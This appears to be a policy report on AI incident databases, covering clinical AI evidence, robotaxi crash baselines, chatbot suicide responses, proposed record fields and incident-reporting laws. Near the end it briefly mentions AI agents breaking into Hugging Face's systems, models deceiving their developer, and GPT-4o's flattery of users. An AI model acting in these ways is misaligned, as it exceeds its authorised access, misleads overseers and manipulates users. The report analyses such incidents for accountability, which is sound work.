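DeepCARS, a Korean system, uses four routine vital signs to predict whether a patient will have a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Three hospitals introduced it at different times. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared about 71,000 admissions before the system was introduced with about 94,000 afterwards. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower and deaths in hospital 15% lower.

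There were 108 cardiac arrests with the system, and the adjusted rate without it implies about 137, so the system would have prevented about 29. The same calculation gives about 173 prevented deaths, six times as many, which is odd for a system that predicts cardiac arrest. Only 1,240 admissions triggered an alert, so the system would have saved about one life for every seven of those admissions, even though the hospitals didn't require staff to respond to alerts. Staff could also see the scores of patients who didn't trigger an alert, and earlier treatment can save people whose hearts would not have stopped on a ward. Still, an improvement in care unrelated to the AI could explain at least part of the result.

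The study has little protection against that possibility. The hospitals' periods with and without the system overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so most of the comparison is between earlier and later years. A disruption of Korea's health system in 2024 also coincided with one hospital's use of DeepCARS. When the researchers compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, the reduction in deaths remained, but the reduction in arrests could have been due to chance. The researchers, four of whom work for DeepCARS's maker, VUNO, call their results "supportive rather than confirmatory".

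An earlier study of the same system, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, had a weaker comparison. Among 2,906 admissions with an alert, the cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% when staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours and 2.07% when they did not. But a patient whose heart stopped ten minutes after the alert, before anyone could respond, would seem to belong in the second group, which would make responding look more effective than it was. A trial that randomized when each of four hospitals would start using DeepCARS has finished recruiting, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, according to its protocol.

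*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomized trials of similar systems and estimated that predictive alarms raised the odds of death by 22%. The interval around that estimate runs from a 39% reduction to a 131% increase, so the trials don't establish whether the alarms prevent deaths or cause them.

That estimate leaves out CONCERN, a large trial that also included intensive care. The system it tested predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Columbia University reports that patients whose care teams used the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, presumably because staff recognised more emergencies early. A hospital that counted unplanned transfers as incidents would have recorded a rise in harm, even though the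 system appeared to reduce deaths.

### When clinicians get used to the AI

AI can also change the baseline. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but this was a before-after study, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

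If so, testing these doctors with the AI switched off would exaggerate its benefit. Suppose they found adenomas in 32% of colonoscopies with AI. That would be 9.6 percentage points above their current unassisted rate, which is how far detection would fall if the AI broke down tomorrow. But it would be only 3.6 points above their rate before they had the AI, which is what the hospital gained by introducing it.

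### Reported rescues and blocked misuse

No trial has measured whether general-purpose chatbots prevent suicides, so people who believe they do often cite users' own accounts. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 3% said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't be turned into a number of lives saved. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and the students couldn't know what would have happened without Replika. The survey could not include users who had died after the chatbot failed to help them, and it was less likely to include people who had given up on it. Applying the 3% to ChatGPT's 153 million weekly US users would give 4.6 million lives saved, but at the ordinary suicide rate, a population of that size would have about 21,000 suicides a year.

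Counting every good response as a rescue would be equally wrong. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded acceptably in about 8 million of the 12 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025, but most of those users would presumably have survived the year anyway. A transcript in which someone describes an attempt in progress and then agrees to call an ambulance is much better evidence of a rescue, and investigators could judge it by the same criteria as a case of alleged harm.

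Allegations that AI prevented harm do not establish what caused the outcome or how often such outcomes occur, and the same is true of the allegations of harm that AIID accepts.

Companies' counts of blocked misuse, such as banned accounts, have a different weakness. These invented figures show two ways in which the count could double:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 with better detection | Year 2 with more misuse |
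|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share blocked | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Blocked | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Not blocked | 80,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |

The company could announce the same success in both cases, even though the number of attempts that got through fell by a quarter in one and doubled in the other. Blocking an attempt also may not prevent harm, because the attempt might have failed anyway or the user might have switched to another company's model.

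When a company stops someone from using its chatbot to write a scam, it prevents harm compared with an unguarded chatbot, but not compared with a world without chatbots. Blocking misuse already lowers $h_1$, the harm rate with AI, and counting it again as a benefit of AI would credit the company for partly solving a problem its product created. A bank that uses AI to catch fraud that people would have committed anyway, however, does prevent harm compared with a world without AI.

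### Whether to subtract

Supporters of netting want to subtract prevented harms from those that occurred, or at least to publish both together. In a statement that Smart Cities Dive quoted, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the highway safety association, objected to judging robotaxis by "overreactions caused by a single viral video". If regulators had responded to Waymo's 64 crashes by taking its cars off the road, and people had driven the 50 million miles instead, there would probably have been about 139 more crashes, involving equally real people. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that the public will rush to pay for one sick child's operation but barely react to a hospital budget cut that will kill people it can't identify. A database of AI harms includes only identifiable victims.

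One objection is that preventing harm doesn't excuse doing wrong. A surgeon who has saved 50 patients still owes compensation to one she injures through carelessness. This is a convincing argument about blame and compensation, and it shows that regulators need harms listed separately from benefits, but it doesn't show that they should ignore the benefits when they decide whether to allow a technology. Insurers, whom Trout and colleagues want to share data on AI incidents, also need a separate list of harms, because they have to pay for the crashes that happened, however many others self-driving cars avoided.

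Another objection is that gains and losses fall on different people. John Rawls made this complaint about utilitarianism, which he thought ignored the distinction between persons. Mammography may be an example. In a small British test that Sánchez describes, readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39% when they used the AI. AI-supported screening might therefore help women overall but harm some whose cancers a radiologist would otherwise have found.

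Supporters of netting can reply that no woman knows in advance which group she will be in, so each has reason to prefer the system that finds more cancers. This is a good reply for screening, but it would be much weaker for a robotaxi service that protected its passengers while hitting more cyclists, because a cyclist who never used the service would bear the risk without the benefit.

Critics also worry, with reason, that companies would choose flattering baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars avoided about 6 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's own baseline for human drivers, but only 0.6 by the IIHS researchers' baseline. Both baselines are defensible, but if companies could subtract prevented harms from their records, Waymo could subtract about ten times as many crashes by using its own.

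### A two-column account

A possible compromise is to report harms and prevented harms side by side without subtracting. Here is how that would look for some of the cases above:

| Case | Harm that occurred with AI | Estimated harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 50 million miles | 64 police-reportable crashes | 139, or fewer if some trips were new |
| MASAI, women screened with AI | 82 interval cancers | 11 (from 33 prevented to 17 added) |
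| Second Penda trial, patients in the AI group | 102 treatment failures | About 23 (from 61 prevented to 5 added) |
| US chatbot conversations about self-harm, 2025 | About 4 million undesired responses | No estimate |

This table keeps the victims visible and shows how uncertain most of the benefits are. However, many readers would do the subtraction themselves and get it wrong. They might conclude that Waymo's net benefit was 139 − 64 = 75 crashes, but the 139 is already net of the 64. They might also think that AI-supported screening did more harm than good, with 82 cancers missed and only 11 prevented.

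The second column would be better if it gave the harm expected without AI (203 crashes, 93 interval cancers and about 125 treatment failures). Readers could then compare like with like. They could also see and challenge the baseline, which a figure for prevented harm doesn't show.

Neither version shows who gained and who lost, so robotaxi crashes would need separate rows for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. For chatbots, the second column should be marked "not estimated", because a blank looks like a zero. The true number could be large and positive or large and negative, since some people in distress would have found better help without a chatbot and others would have found none.

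## What an incident record would need and who could supply it

Each record in an AI incident database should show how the AI was involved, how certain that is, and where to find a comparable rate. About ten fields would be enough, but filling them in would be difficult because developers, hospitals, insurers and regulators each hold different parts of the information, and the new incident reporting laws don't appear to require usage figures.

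### Ten fields

The existing databases have little in common. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and found only six fields in both: ID, title, description, date of the event, developer and deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). A better record could keep those six and expand the date into the second of these ten fields:

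| Field | What to enter | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Harm or near miss, and how severe | Victim, deployer or hospital |
| Dates | When the event happened, when someone noticed it and when someone first reported it | Victim, deployer or journalist |
| Route of discovery | Automated monitor, complaint, lawsuit, news story, inspection or research | Whoever files the report |
| AI involvement | Present, contributing or necessary | Investigator or editor |
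| Confidence | How sure the investigator is about the AI's involvement, and on what evidence | Investigator or editor |
| Alternative causes | Anything else that could explain the harm | Deployer, hospital or investigator |
| System version | Model or software version, and the date of its last change | Developer |
| Unit of exposure | The kind of occasion on which this harm could happen | Editor or researcher |
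| Usage data | A link to figures on how many such occasions there were | Developer, deployer or regulator |
| Baseline | A link to the rate without AI | Insurer, hospital or researcher |

The involvement field leaves out "implicated" because that is true of every entry.

Each answer should also be marked "known", "estimated" or "unknown", an idea from the reporting template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, as AIID's editors explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), and a form that required definite answers would mostly collect guesses.

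An incident record would need to include how the incident was discovered, because counts depend on how hard people look. *Open Problems* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a company running such a service installed better monitors, its count would rise, and information about how each incident was discovered would help explain the increase.

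Recording several dates for each incident helps estimate totals for recent years, whose counts are always incomplete. Suppose that in the past, editors had entered 60% of a year's incidents by the following April. If they have entered 90 incidents for the latest year by that point, the eventual total will probably be about 90/0.6 = 150, provided the delays haven't changed.

Complaints tend to go to the company nearest the user. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. This suggests that the company running an AI app will often know more about its failures than the developer of the underlying model. The developer may not know what the app is for. *Open Problems*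 surveyed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace what happens downstream.

### The Cruise crash as an entry

The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows why one event may need two entries. Another car threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her.

| Field | Second impact | Dragging |
|---|---|---|
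| Outcome | Harm; share of her injuries unknown | Harm; share of her injuries unknown |
| Date of event | October 2, 2023 | October 2, 2023 |
| Date of report | October 3, to federal regulators | October 24, to the public |
| Route of discovery | Cruise's own report | California's DMV heard of it from another government agency |
| AI involvement | Contributing | Necessary |
| Confidence | Low: a human driver might also have hit her | High: the car's data show what the software did |
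| Alternative causes | The driver of the other car | None known |
| System version | Software in use before the November 2023 recall | Same |
| Unit of exposure | Driverless miles | Collisions with a pedestrian |
| Usage data | Unknown for this version | Unknown for this version |
| Baseline | Human drivers in the same emergency: unknown | Human drivers who drag someone after hitting them: unknown |

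The report dates are three weeks apart because Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. The agency later fined the company $1.5 million for the omission. A database with one date and one description per incident would have hidden both the delay and the difference in the AI's role.

The unit of exposure also differs. A car can drag a pedestrian only after hitting one, so driverless miles would be a poor measure of how well the software handles the moments after a collision. Cruise could have supplied the missing usage data. The baselines for human drivers would have required research, because drivers who drag someone may flee and never explain what they noticed.

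Even with these gaps, the entry would help an engineer at another company, who could find out whether their own car checks for people underneath before pulling over after a collision.

### Keeping rates in a separate table

Usage figures and baselines shouldn't be typed into each record. One rate applies to many incidents, and researchers revise rates long after an incident is over. It is simpler to keep them in a second table and have each record point to the relevant row. The monitoring questions that Mengesha and colleagues devised could serve as row titles, since they already define the opportunity, the harm and the period. Here are three rows, two of them with figures from studies already described:

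| Question | Exposure | Harms | Rate with AI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often did driverless Waymo cars have police-reportable crashes, July 2021 to December 2024? | 49.96 million miles | 64 | 1.28 per million miles | 4.06 per million miles (human drivers in the same urban areas) |
| How often did chatbots respond badly to US users about suicide or self-harm in 2025? | About 12 million conversations | About 4 million | 33% | Not estimated |
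| How often did Cruise's cars drag a pedestrian after hitting one in 2023? | Unknown | At least 1 | Unknown | Unknown |

The harm counts in this table should generally come from a source with nearly complete coverage, or include an estimate of the missing cases, rather than use the database's own count alone. Dividing AIID's six individual cases for 2025 by 12 million conversations would give a rate of one in 2 million, which looks precise but mainly reflects how few cases reach the news.

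Such coverage is possible. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. With a recording probability this high and well measured, 100 reports imply about 110 collisions.

A separate table can also hold competing baselines. Waymo's estimate of the human injury crash rate in San Francisco is five times the IIHS researchers' estimate, and readers should see both. If editors had to pick one baseline for each record, a disagreement about method would end up scattered across hundreds of entries.

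### What the law requires

Four legal duties now cover incidents involving AI in general, though one hasn't started yet:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | August 2, 2026, but see below |
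| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | 2027 |

*Article 73* has formally applied since August, but it has little to apply to yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's timetable. Under the new *Article 113*, the rules that determine which stand-alone systems are high-risk start only on December 2, 2027. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit and policing, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*,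 2025), but no final version seems to have followed.

None of the four duties appears to require a company to report how often people use its system, and none requires authorities to publish individual reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Without usage figures, that summary will have the same weakness as AIID's annual totals. By contrast, California's new vehicle rules require every company with self-driving cars on public roads to report its mileage.

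The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it, when the manufacturer realised that it had to be reported, and when the report was submitted. An authority would help researchers estimate reporting delays even if it published only these dates, without naming the companies.

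Article 72 may offer the best way to get usage data through EU law. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and collect relevant data, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it doesn't say how to analyse the data. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must publish guidance by September 2, 2027, including a voluntary template for monitoring plans. In that template, the Commission could ask each provider to name a unit of exposure and count it.

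Many serious events also fall below the legal thresholds. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident didn't qualify, though OpenAI did notify the EU.

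### Proposals that would mostly add reports

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face case as its main example. It recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the worst cases, and developers who reported early and candidly would get some legal protection. The brief also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve and for better ways to trace an agent to its operator.

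These changes would greatly improve accounts of individual incidents, but none of the brief's seven recommendations concerns usage figures or baselines. Adding near misses would also disrupt the counts. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. If a hospital had counted only the harmful 18%, including the rest would raise its total to more than five times the old figure, with no change in safety. The record therefore needs a field for outcome.

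Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who reports, and who receives the reports
- which types of incident to cover
- whether to include hazards and near misses
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can be anonymous
- what happens after a report

All seven affect the chance that a harm gets recorded, so the framework is useful for thinking about that probability, but it does not include exposure.

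*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It covers only the monitoring of AI systems themselves and excludes measures of how widely people adopt AI. This limit kept the project manageable, but a company could follow the resulting research agenda and learn a lot about its failures without learning their rate. One participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", a problem that usage data alone wouldn't solve.

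The OECD's common reporting framework of 2025 has 29 criteria. It is strongest on context and causes, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor and whether people relied on it too much. *Open Problems* compares it with the Commission's form and one from CSET. The comparison covers dates, systems, causes and effects, but not the number of uses or the rate of similar harm without AI. The template that *Open Problems* proposes includes the number of people affected, but not the number who used the system unharmed. Adding two links to a table of rates would fix this without making the form much longer.

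Abraham and colleagues are an exception, since they say accurate monitoring depends on better exposure reporting. They also suggest regulators could use their phases, such as "rapid expansion", to decide when a type of incident needs closer supervision. That seems premature while the phases for self-driving cars disagree so badly with California's collision reports.

### Reasons to collect less

Developers can learn from a database without rates, and asking AIID's volunteers to become statisticians could harm the work they do well. Wei and Heim also found that systems rarely manage to serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a penalty keep quiet. These are good reasons to have someone else maintain the rates in a separate table, but weaker reasons to have no rates, because journalists and analysts already treat the counts as a measure of danger.

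Longer forms might also discourage people from reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or vague requirements can deter reporters or overwhelm officials with poor data. They would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expresses less concern about the burden, because a company has to report only when something goes wrong, and officials can ask for less paperwork about minor events.

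That reply doesn't cover usage data, which a company has to collect even when nothing goes wrong. But companies already count uses to bill customers and plan capacity. The extra work is sorting uses by purpose, which OpenAI has done at least once for conversations about suicide. Victims and volunteers wouldn't have to supply these figures, so the public form could stay short.

Companies may say that usage by purpose is a trade secret, and sometimes they will be right. A sudden rise in medical conversations, for example, could show competitors where to invest. A regulator could receive the figures in confidence and publish only the rate, but this protects less than it seems to. If the regulator reports 40 incidents and a rate of 2 per million conversations, anyone can work out that there were

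$$E = \frac{C}{h} = \frac{40}{2/1{,}000{,}000} = 20 \text{ million}$$

conversations. (This assumes that the 40 are all the incidents.) Publishing the rate as "between 1 and 5 per million" would widen the answer to between 8 and 40 million. Publishing a year late would also help. To show whether the rate had gone up, the regulator would need to publish only the percentage change.

Privacy is a serious obstacle for some kinds of data. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that even the times and details in an incident report could help someone identify a user. But most of the table of rates needs only totals, and a national total of conversations about self-harm doesn't identify anyone. Publishers should withhold totals small enough to risk identifying people, such as the number of teenagers in one town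 who discussed suicide. Linking individuals' chatbot use to their medical records is far more intrusive and should be done in a supervised study, not a public database.

Companies can also manipulate published rates, as California's disengagement reports showed, but they can improve raw counts just as easily by disclosing less. With a rate, the main new danger is that the company will pad the denominator, so someone else should choose the unit and check the figures. Loopholes can also be closed. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

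### What to add first

Ranked by how much each would improve the evidence for its cost, the additions would come in roughly this order:

1. Dates and route of discovery. Editors can often find these in the articles they already read. They would help explain sudden jumps in the count, such as the one caused by the search through Kosovo's local news.
2. AI involvement, confidence and alternative causes. AIID's editors already have to think about these when they decide whether to accept an incident, so the main cost is writing down the answer. A language model could make a first attempt at old entries. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* already uses one to rate the severity of every AIID incident, and reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A model can't recover facts that the original articles left out, though.
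3. Usage totals by purpose. These would add the most, because there is no rate without them. They come third only because editors can't obtain them on their own. A few companies account for most chatbot use, so a handful of quarterly figures would go a long way. Voluntary disclosure probably won't be enough. When US railways got a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.
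4. Baselines. Each one takes real research, but it then serves every incident of its kind. Driving already has several, and court citations would be a sensible next choice because the old filings still exist.
5. System version. Investigators need it badly, and developers know it. It does less for rates, since most versions would have too few harms to compare. The exception is a sudden failure after an update, like the GPT-4o flattery that Ezell and colleagues describe.
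6. Links between individuals' AI use and their health records. These may be the only way to learn whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide, but they cost the most in money and privacy. Two or three large studies would be worth more than a field that most records leave blank.
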